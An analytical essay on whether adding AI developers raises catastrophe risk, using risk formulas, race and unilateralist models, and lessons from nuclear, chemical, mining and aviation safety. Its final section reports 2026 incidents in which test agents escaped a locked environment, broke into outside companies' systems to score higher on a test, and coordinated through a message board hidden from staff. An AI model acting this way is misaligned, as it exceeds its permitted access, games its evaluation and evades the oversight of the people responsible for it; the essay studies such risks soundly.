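Biology is likely to be worse, since a new vaccine needs factories and clinics as well as a design. A government with rules already drafted could tighten the screening of DNA orders within six months, but it could not build much new vaccine capacity in that time. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for one biological danger had already begun, because OpenAI had said its models were close to helping novices create known threats. The buffer helps only if someone uses it, and in May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor still called the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. They blame decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures,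 and the number of agencies that would have to work together.

If the careless actor leads, no one has a stronger system to contain its mistakes, and others have no time to prepare beyond what good forecasts provide. Resilience might still limit the damage, since some defences do not depend on having the best AI. The size of the lead matters a great deal. In spring 2026 the top three companies were so close that a careless one would have faced two nearly equal rivals. But if a system could speed up its own development, a lead of a few weeks might become much larger before anyone else knew about it, especially if the developer kept its best model private.

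Only a few companies can be in this position, though, and a crisis might reach all of them. The many actors with less advanced models matter mainly for biological attack, because someone who wants to start a pandemic does not need the best model.

### Was nuclear war any different?

One government's error could have been enough for disaster in the Cold War too. If Soviet leaders had launched their missiles because of the false alarm in 1983, the United States would have retaliated. Avoiding war by mistake was a weakest-link problem, though it involved very few actors. The difference between nuclear weapons and AI therefore cannot be whether a single failure could cause disaster.

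The nuclear problem was worse in one respect. Bostrom doubts that any technology can protect a country from nuclear weapons at reasonable cost. If he is right, no careful government could have protected everyone else from a careless one. AI may allow a best-shot solution, in which a careful leader finds and repairs the flaws that others would exploit. This is a reason for optimism about AI, at least where defence is feasible.

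Deterrence made the nuclear case safer than AI in one respect, since fear of retaliation gave even a selfish and reckless government a reason to hold back. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had forces that could survive a first strike, partly because submarines were hard to find. Bostrom notes that this was technical luck. If submarines had been easy to track, whoever struck first might have escaped retaliation, and each side would have had good reason to fear an imminent attack.

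The threat of retaliation does not deter an actor that never decided to attack, such as a developer that loses control of a system by mistake. It can at most encourage the developer to be careful beforehand, and if the disaster would kill the developer's staff anyway, a fine adds little to their reasons for care. Deterrence also fails against the apocalyptic residual, some of whom would go ahead even if they were certain to be caught. Of the dangers discussed here, deterrence works best against the one most like nuclear war, a government deliberately using AI as a weapon.

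Deterrence did not prevent nuclear accidents either, and it made false alarms more dangerous because each side was ready to retaliate quickly. A fair comparison is between an AI failure and a nuclear accident, and governments learned to prevent many of those. They could take the necessary precautions because a nuclear weapon deters attack even while it sits unused in a silo. An AI developer earns nothing from a model that nobody runs, so it must accept some risk of failure as long as it is in business.

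*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) lists further differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Outsiders find it harder to check what an AI developer is doing than to inspect a weapons programme, civilian and military AI are hard to separate, and the same systems could bring both wealth and military power. These differences are plausible and don't depend on the number of actors, so they would remain in a race between only two AI developers. Dasdan's estimate that AI is orders of magnitude harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons deserves less weight, because it comes from a preliminary working paper and depends on the author's judgement of how severe each condition is.

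Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for AI accidents. A reactor accident mostly harms the country where it happens, so governments had no reason to race each other towards unsafe reactors, and public anger held the industry back in many places. If AI accidents also mostly harm those who cause them, careless actors will learn from their own losses and a single failure will not ruin everyone. But in 2026, models under test broke into outside companies' systems, which suggests that even a fairly minor AI accident can harm others.

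## How does the risk change as actors are added?

If any one actor can cause a disaster, each new actor is one more chance for it to happen. Suppose that each of n actors has a probability p of causing a disaster over some period, and that one actor's luck has no bearing on another's. A single actor gets through the period safely with probability 1 − p. All of them get through with probability 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is therefore:

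1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5 per cent, the total risk is about 10 per cent for two actors, 37 per cent for nine and 64 per cent for twenty. Two governments faced each other over Cuba, nine have nuclear weapons today, and twenty is somewhat more than the current number of frontier and near-frontier AI developers. To keep the total at 10 per cent, two actors could each run a risk of about 5.1 per cent, but twenty could each run only about 0.5 per cent, roughly a tenth as much.

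These numbers illustrate how risks add up and are not estimates. Nobody knows p for an AI developer, and it may be far below 5 per cent. If it were 0.01 per cent, a hundred developers would together pose a risk of only 1 per cent. But tiny risks still matter if there are enough actors. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with a downloaded model, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63 per cent.

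### Shared causes and unequal care

AI developers use similar methods, hire from the same pool of researchers and sometimes train on each other's outputs, so a hidden flaw in one company's models may well be in the others' too. If each actor's own risk stays at 5 per cent, shared causes like this lower the total risk that at least one actor fails, because the failures overlap. If either everybody fails or nobody does, the total is 5 per cent for any number of actors. In a less extreme case, suppose there is a 2.5 per cent chance of a shared flaw that would make all twenty actors fail, and the rest of each actor's 5 per cent is independent. The total is then 42 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if all the risk were independent.

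This is less reassuring than it seems, because a bad method that everyone copies also raises each actor's own risk. Shared causes also increase the danger when serious harm requires many actors to fail at once. If twenty independent actors each have a 5 per cent chance of failing, ten of them will practically never fail together. If one shared flaw causes all the failures instead, all twenty fail together 5 per cent of the time.

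Actors also differ in how careful they are. Nineteen actors that each carry a 0.5 per cent risk have a total risk of about 9 per cent. Adding one actor with a 20 per cent risk raises the total to about 27 per cent, so that one actor adds twice as much risk as the other nineteen combined. A twentieth actor as careful as the rest would have added less than half a percentage point.

### If a crisis teaches most of them

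Even if every actor learns from a crisis, a larger group remains much more dangerous than a smaller one. If a crisis frightens twenty actors into each halving their risk, from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, the total risk falls from 64 per cent to 40 per cent. With two actors, the same change would reduce the total risk from 10 per cent to 5 per cent.

If one of the twenty actors does not learn, the total risk is 41 per cent instead of 40, which counts against the objection from numbers. One actor that fails to learn could cause the disaster, but it hardly makes a disaster more likely if it was no more dangerous than the others to begin with. It would take many such actors to undo most of the benefit of learning. If ten of the twenty learned nothing, the total would be 54 per cent.

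An actor that doesn't learn from a crisis matters greatly only if it is far more dangerous than the rest. In the group with one reckless member, a crisis that halves the risk from the nineteen careful actors but not from the reckless one lowers the total risk only from 27 per cent to 24. A crisis that halves only the reckless actor's risk lowers the total to 18. Unfortunately, the careful actors are probably easier to alarm, since they already believed in the danger.

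### Well-meaning actors who disagree

An actor can be dangerous without being reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and have no bias in either direction. Each can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The unilateralist's curse is that the group will take harmful steps more often as more of its members can act on their own judgement.

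In the model, a step has a true value for the world that nobody knows. Each actor estimates it with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the step is harmful, one large enough overestimate will make it happen, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. The formula is the same as before, but p is now the chance that one actor mistakes a harmful step for a good one. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has a 16 per cent chance of going ahead. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent. With ten, roughly the number of organisations that publish the weights of large models, it is 82 per cent.

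Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

An actor who understands the curse should go ahead only if its estimate exceeds a cut-off above zero. If nobody else wants to go ahead, their reluctance is evidence that the estimate is too high. When the true value varies as much as the errors do, the best cut-off is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. Actors can also pool their evidence, or take a vote and accept the result. Requiring everyone's consent would go too far, because the curse also applies to vetoes. If any one actor can block a step, as with a treaty that every signatory must ratify, someone will block good steps too often.

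A crisis could greatly reduce the risk if it made the estimates more accurate. If the typical error halved, each of the ten organisations would have about a 2 per cent chance of getting it wrong instead of 16, and the chance that at least one did would fall from 82 per cent to 21. But a vivid event can push everyone's judgement in the same wrong direction, as the lessons of Munich did.

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested how people behave when each of them can impose an outcome on everyone. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios. In others, members of the public played games for money. Everyone who could act had the same goal but different information.

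In one game, a group must open one of two boxes, A or B, only one of which contains a reward. The group opens B if any member chooses it, and otherwise opens A. Each player privately receives a hint and the probability that it is right, which ranges from 51 to 100 per cent. Players decide beforehand how reliable a hint for B must be for them to choose B.

In 2025, Baldava's *Unilateralist* built a computer model of this game, fitted approximately to the experimental results. In groups of three, players on average want a hint to be about 76 per cent reliable before they act, which is close to the best cut-off of 75 per cent. In groups of twenty, the best cut-off rises to about 94 per cent, but the players' average stays at 76. Raising the reward from a cent to a dollar raises their cut-off by only about four percentage points.

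Across the experiments, Lewis and colleagues found two opposing tendencies. People often acted when their own information only slightly favored acting, even though others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes held them back. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. The second helped most when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. If AI developers behave similarly, a handful of frontier companies would partly correct for the curse by themselves, especially if a crisis raised the perceived stakes, while a larger group would do worse. However, the experiments leave out investors and rivals, who give a company reasons to act that are unrelated to the common good.

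There is also a case for acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an online forum, argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and conformity already hold people back, so a general rule against acting alone would mostly slow progress. Its examples include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, the medical pioneer Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who did not pass on the false alarm in 1983. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this history, and find it embarrassing that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They answer that mavericks may have done good because past societies were too conformist, or that humanity may have been lucky.

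The essay's examples support cautious or reversible independent action better than they support publishing a model that nobody can recall. Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, which they could have stopped doing if he had been wrong, and Petrov declined to take a dangerous step. One can therefore consistently want many people to be able to warn, object and refuse, but only a few to be able to release such a model. The essay accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for special caution, though it describes altruists acting alone as at most a minor part of that problem. That is probably true of AI, since companies also have commercial reasons to release models.

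### Rivals in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team would mind losing.

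The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning goes up by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster if it wins, which happens 1/n of the time. At the point where no team gains by changing its safety level, benefit and cost are equal:

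s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

With n teams, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n. If μ and e are both 1, the chance is 50 per cent for two teams, 80 per cent for five and 95 per cent for twenty.

These totals rise because extra teams make whoever wins less careful. A team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about what would happen if it won. This differs from the basic formula, where each extra actor adds another chance to fail, because only one team ever builds the AI.

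Information usually increases the danger too. With two teams and the same settings, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent when each team learns its own capability. A team that knows it is weak must take risks to have any hope of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this kind of behaviour. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts its precautions when it sees a rival close behind.

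The exception is that more teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. If μ is 6 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that when states learn about each other's capabilities, they compete less if those capabilities are far apart, but may cut corners to get ahead if they are close. The frontier AI companies were nearly level in spring 2026, so they were closer to the second, more dangerous case.

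Knowing whether a rival has stopped is more clearly helpful than knowing how capable it is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms advancing a technology whose risk of disaster grows as they go. If each immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point, because a firm can stop knowing that its rival will see this and want to stop too. The argument extends to more than two firms. But if firms notice a stop only after a long delay, each may keep going because the other does, until there is a disaster. The same can happen if they doubt that their rivals are rational. Dozens of developers would find it harder than two to watch each other this closely, and nobody can watch everyone who runs a model at home.

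### Do more rivals always race harder?

Economists disagree about how adding actors changes the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative chance of catastrophe of 53 per cent with two competing companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. In the main calculation, an extra company adds danger only by changing how fast the companies go, so the whole increase comes from racing harder. With more companies, each one takes account of a smaller share of the danger it adds and has more rivals to win the market from. The 75 per cent figure is an assumption from a published scenario, and the other figures depend on it, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

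Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that the danger grows with the number of firms. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. They do so because, as Dziuda points out in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they race.

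*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, two competitors are the worst case, at least when the prize is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. This is because a small cut in safety is less likely to decide the winner when there are many rivals. The model also assumes the extreme case of a shared cause, in which catastrophe strikes if anyone crosses a single unknown threshold. Only the most reckless actor's choice affects whether that happens, so careful newcomers add no risk.

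But a single non-learner does much more harm in Polborn's model than in the basic formula. An actor that is more careful than the most reckless one gives up some chance of winning without making anybody safer. It therefore relaxes its precautions, and in the end all the actors are as reckless as the one that cares most about winning. In the example with twenty actors, one non-learner raised the total risk only from 40 per cent to 41 because the other nineteen stayed careful. If they went back to their old habits to keep up, the total risk would return to 64 per cent.

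The main danger from a developer that ignores a crisis may therefore be that it pressures its competitors to relax their own precautions. This pressure is weaker when the precautions benefit the company that takes them. A company that can prevent an accident of its own by testing its models still has a reason to test them when a rival does not. The pressure also comes mostly from rivals that could win the market, so a small open-weight developer that learned nothing would put less pressure on the frontier companies than another frontier company would.

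### How more actors could make everyone safer

The basic formula can also favour safety. If one reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of finding a dangerous flaw in a model, twenty independent reviewers have a 99 per cent chance that at least one of them will find it. Independence matters here too, because reviewers who share tools and assumptions will tend to miss the same flaws. Safety research benefits similarly, since more groups can try more approaches and one good result may be useful to all of them. But even after someone finds a solution, every developer whose models have the flaw still has to fix it.

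Much of this benefit is available without adding developers. An auditor or a university laboratory can examine a model without being able to release it, and so adds scrutiny with almost no risk. Releasing a model's weights openly lets many more people examine it, but also gives it to people who want to misuse it.

A new developer can help if it is careful enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious, publicly funded entrant would help in some circumstances, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. Gan finds that if all companies published their discoveries about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. But companies publish late and keep some work private. Gan's model also concerns companies losing control of AI and leaves out foreign rivals, who could use what the companies published.

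More actors also produce more small failures from which everyone can learn. Whether this outweighs the added risk depends on how much each lesson reduces the risk of disaster. Suppose every actor starts with a 5 per cent risk of causing a disaster, and each has one minor accident before any disaster can happen. All the actors learn from each accident, which cuts their remaining risk by a fixed proportion. The table shows the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster after all the minor accidents have happened.

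| Number of actors | No shared learning | Each accident cuts everyone's risk by 5% | Each accident cuts everyone's risk by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 9 | 37% | 25% | 16% |
| 20 | 64% | 30% | 11% |

Shared learning helps large groups most, and in the last column twenty actors are safer than nine. As a rule of thumb, a new actor lowers the total risk only if the lesson from its accident cuts everyone's risk by more than 1/n, where n is the number of actors including the new one. The third actor's accident would have to cut the risk by more than a third, and the twentieth's by more than a twentieth. This makes it hard for a larger group to be safer than a very small one. Even when each accident cuts the risk by 10 per cent, the total doesn't fall below its two-actor level until there are 27 actors.

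The example relies on optimistic assumptions about learning. It assumes that actors disclose their accidents, that a lesson from one system applies to all the others, and that actors learn as much from the twentieth accident as from the first. It also assumes that the minor accidents come first. If twenty developers reach a dangerous capability within a few months of each other, they will take many of their risks before they have had time to learn from anyone's mistakes.

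## Have industries with many operators learned from one another's accidents?

Civilian nuclear power, where many companies run reactors, is the usual example of an industry whose members learn from one another's accidents, but they did this poorly at first. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators made matters worse, and part of a reactor core melted. Nobody was hurt. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, President Carter's investigators found that the same valve problem had occurred eleven other times and that the industry had not shared the information. Most companies saw learning from other plants as a side activity. Utility executives tended to treat a reactor like a coal-fired power station and looked mainly at how much electricity it produced.

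### How American reactor operators policed each other

Before the end of 1979 the American operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they pay for themselves. INPO sends experienced plant staff to inspect every American reactor. It grades each plant and announces the grades at a closed meeting of the chief executives, where the head of a badly run company has to face all the others. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how bad safety practices were before the accident and how INPO helped to change them.

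The operators had good reason to care about each other's plants, because an American law, the Price-Anderson Act, requires them all to help pay for a major accident at any one of them. The nuclear commentator Jack Devanney argues that they realized only after Three Mile Island that they were insuring one another. He adds that INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but that a plant could hardly get insurance without it. Insurers also use INPO's ratings to set premiums, and investors use them to judge utility shares.

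INPO could also turn to the government. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that it twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. They quote Rees's description of the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It also helped that the utilities competed very little, so a company lost nothing by explaining a mistake to the others.

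Safety improved on the available measures. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the 2000s it usually went a whole year without one. INPO was not solely responsible, since the regulator rewrote many of its rules after 1979 and every shutdown costs a utility money. Meltdowns are too rare for anyone to measure directly whether they have become less likely.

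Not every lesson reached every plant. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that 76 high-priority safety improvements were still outstanding at a total of at least 62 plants. The regulator had marked some of these problems as resolved as early as 1978. One of them, which could contribute to a meltdown, had come back four times in eleven years.

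### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Soviet Union failed to learn from earlier events at its reactors even though they all had a single owner, the state. Events at the Leningrad plant in 1975 and at Ignalina in Lithuania in 1983 had pointed to the design flaws that helped to destroy a reactor at Chernobyl in April 1986. Some of this information reached designers, operators and regulators, but an international advisory group later concluded that it was "essentially ignored".

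Operators around the world responded to Chernobyl by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, as a kind of global INPO. Western operators could easily have dismissed the accident, since they had different reactors and ran them differently. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences lists the usual excuses after a foreign accident: we don't build our reactors that way, we don't operate them that way, and we understand the physics. AI developers could say much the same about a rival's model.

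WANO copied INPO's inspections but lacked INPO's means of putting pressure on members. It had no real authority over its members, could not call on a regulator and did not affect their insurance premiums, so it mainly shared information. Its inspectors also concentrated on how staff ran a plant and paid much less attention to whether the plant's design was adequate for its site.

That omission mattered at Fukushima. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators. Without cooling, three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), belonged to WANO and could have learned from the Le Blayais plant in France, where a storm in December 1999 caused flooding that disabled some safety equipment. The French improved their flood defences afterwards. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated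 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres, far above what the plant could withstand, and its managers asked for more study.

The Japanese government admitted afterwards that the plant's tsunami defences were based on folklore and the traces of past waves, without properly considering how often very large earthquakes recur. Other countries could not dismiss the accident with the usual excuses, because they had reactors of the same design and ran them in much the same way. American inspectors then found that some sites in the United States were not ready for an accident involving several reactors at once. In its 32 years, INPO had not prepared them for this kind of accident, which had never happened at an American plant.

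### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the entire chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent to 14. In polls, people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

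The programme's codes listed more than a hundred management practices but let companies choose their own targets. A firm could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself every year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. A board member described this arrangement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No outsider had to check the assessments, and the association had never expelled a member for doing too little.

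King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other firms. They used government records of toxic emissions from about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. The members, which numbered 130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996, were dirtier than comparable firms. They also improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms. The data therefore do not firmly show that membership made companies worse, and they provide no evidence that it made them better.

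The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Members kept cutting theirs at about the same pace after 1990, while non-members began cutting faster, possibly because the programme drew critics' attention to them.

King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties, which let a dirty company join, look respectable and change little. They also point out that the members shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing what people think. This may have worked, since Barnett and King found that the programme reduced the harm that members' troubles did to the rest of the industry. If so, it made chemical companies less dependent on each other's behaviour and gave them less reason to police it.

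Emissions differ from accidents, and members may have reported theirs more honestly. The industry later tightened the programme. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill preferred the nuclear model, which it discussed in a chapter called *Safety is not proprietary*. Morse's *BP Deepwater Horizon* summarises the commission's report as saying that oil companies should create a self-policing body like INPO to supplement government regulation.

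### How far a lesson travels

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, studied American coal mines between 1983 and 2006 and found that they learned from one another's accidents, but much less than from their own. The data covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents. A fatal accident reduced the chance of another at the same mine by about 85 per cent over the next two years. For American mines in general, the reduction was 2.5 to 3 per cent. These figures come from a summary by Madsen's university, BYU.

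A small effect can still matter when it applies to thousands of mines. There were about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 3 per cent reduction would prevent about one a year. An average mine has a fatal accident only once in 250 years, so making a single mine much safer for two years prevents almost none. If the estimate is right, the lesson prevented more fatal accidents at all the other mines together than at the mine that had the accident. But an effect this small is hard to separate from everything else that was changing in the industry.

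The same figure is less encouraging for AI, which has far fewer developers. A twentieth actor would make the group safer only if the reduction per accident were above 5 per cent, and coal mines fell short of that even after people had died. If AI developers learned at the mines' rate of 3 per cent, the total risk in the earlier example of twenty actors would fall only from 64 per cent to 42 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for two actors.

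The benefit at the mine that had the accident was gone after about five years, and Madsen suspects that staff turnover of 37 per cent a year was partly to blame. At other mines the benefit was greatest three or four years after the accident, probably because of tighter regulation. Much of the apparent learning from others may therefore have been compliance with new rules. UT Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes a similar cycle across industries, in which companies concentrate on safety after a serious error, then shift their attention back to efficiency and innovation.

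Organisations that launch rockets have retained more from their failures than from their successes. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined launches by companies and governments in nine countries from 1957 to 2004. There were more than 4,600 launches and 426 failures, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, and after a year they kept 89 per cent of what a failure had taught them, compared with 34 per cent for a success. These estimates concern an organisation's own experience, and passing a lesson on to others seems to be harder. The Space Review reports that after losing a Delta rocket in 1986, the American launch industry inspected its rockets' wiring and developed new tools and procedures, but the same kind of failure happened again twelve years later.

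Airlines have learned from one another's accidents better than most industries have. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used American data from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines became safer after other airlines' accidents as well as their own.

Haunschild and Sullivan's earlier study, *Learning from Complexity* (2002), suggests that this learning was uneven. It followed 310 American airlines through 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents between 1983 and 1997. Airlines that flew several types of aircraft improved as the industry gained experience, while airlines with few types learned only from their own mishaps. Haunschild and Sullivan measured the industry's experience in miles flown, so the result includes the effects of better technology and new regulations as well as lessons from accidents. They suggest that the airlines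 with more types of aircraft had departments to study industry data and faced more pressure from regulators.

The airlines that learned least from others were those with few aircraft types, and they had 7.4 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, against 2.8 for the rest. AI may follow the same pattern, since a developer with a small safety team has fewer people to read about other companies' failures and check whether its own models have the same fault.

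Even a large airline can miss a direct warning. In 1995, British Airways recommended changing the Concorde's water deflector. Investigators of the Air France Concorde crash in 2000 found that Air France had not made the change.

### Near-misses that look like successes

People learn much less from an accident that almost happened. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew about a near-miss made riskier choices than people who did not. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds.

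NASA had made this mistake itself. In 2002 a piece of insulation broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster rocket. The mission succeeded, and University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) says there was little follow-up. In early 2003 insulation broke off again during the launch of Columbia, and the resulting damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. A major investigation came only after this disaster, and it made 29 recommendations.

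The security writer Bruce Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate a danger when they think of a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur. Thinking of it as a disaster that nearly occurred has the opposite effect. Airlines show the same tendency. Madsen and colleagues found that they improved after near-misses only when the danger was obvious. For example, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), airlines take a fire on board seriously but tend to overlook an aircraft that rolls on the runway when it should be standing still.

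Aviation found a partial remedy after a crash in 1974. A TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of such events from pilots and controllers, removed the names and published the lessons. NASA does not regulate airlines, so pilots have less to fear from reporting a mistake to it.

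### Could AI developers learn in the same way?

American reactor operators shared their losses, reported incidents to a body that passed on the lessons, and could punish an operator that lagged on safety through its insurance or licence. They also had almost no newcomers to teach. Chemical companies shared little except a reputation. Two industries are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most, but AI developers do not fully meet any of them.

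A serious AI accident would probably bring new laws and public anger on every developer in the country where it happened. Fukushima had this effect in Japan, where only two reactors were running a year later. But AI developers do not have to pay for each other's accidents, and they compete much harder than utilities did, so one company's accident may bring its rivals more customers. Insurance is not yet much help either, since several large insurers asked American regulators in late 2025 for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

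AI developers exchange some information. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models and published the results, a small step towards peer inspection. The forum relies on its members' goodwill, which makes it more like WANO than INPO. The leading Chinese developers do not belong to it.

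Sharing between countries is harder still. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. Ding found that governments need a great deal of trust to share the more complex safety technologies, because explaining them can reveal secrets. Advice on making an AI model safer may also reveal how its developer trained it.

Governments have begun to require incident reports. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but its definition mostly covers events in which somebody is hurt or killed. It probably did not cover the 2026 incidents in which models under test broke into outside companies' systems, which are the kind of near-miss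 that companies are most likely to ignore.

California also keeps the reports confidential and plans to publish only an anonymous yearly summary, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may encourage honesty, as it does with pilots, but a yearly summary is slow for an industry in which open-weight models catch up within four to ten months. The law applies only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, about seventeen times Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Kimi K2.5. Many near-frontier developers may therefore not have to report anything.

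An industry struggles to punish laggards on its own, partly because competition law limits the penalties that rival companies can agree to impose. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs "informed outsiders" who can inspect a company and penalise it. The American and British government institutes that tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026 were informed outsiders, but they could not penalise Z.ai.

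New AI developers also arrive much faster than new reactor operators did. American regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, so INPO could work with much the same companies for decades. In AI, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI were all founded in 2023. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may never have heard of any earlier accident, and does not have to join any organization before using it.

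All these industries also had time to learn. Rocket builders could learn from 426 failures in 47 years, and American coal mine operators from 938 fatal accidents in 24 years. After each accident, there were people left to apply the lesson. If the worst AI accident left no one to do so, developers could learn only from the smaller ones that came before it. At a coal mine, a minor accident reduced the chance of a fatal one by 7 per cent for a year.

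## Who changed course after the AI incidents of 2026?

AI developers had their first serious scare in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had left a locked test environment and broken into other companies' computers to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names two of the companies as Modal Labs and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, counts five services, including Hugging Face. The damage was small and nobody was hurt, but no one had told the agents to attack these companies. OpenAI staff later said at a security conference that the agents had been working together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees did not know about.

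Other companies soon reported similar accidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had got into real computer systems in three incidents, after a mistake in setting up an outside firm's test environment. On 4 August the British AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during an AISI test. In all these cases the testers had deliberately switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards. On 8 August The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) listed Meta among the companies with recent breaches, and Google later confirmed that its models had also entered real systems.

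By the autumn, four of the five companies that had reached the frontier had seen their own models break into somebody else's systems. Only xAI had not reported such a case. This makes 2026 an easier test than the situation described in the objection from numbers, because most of the companies at the frontier could learn from an accident of their own.

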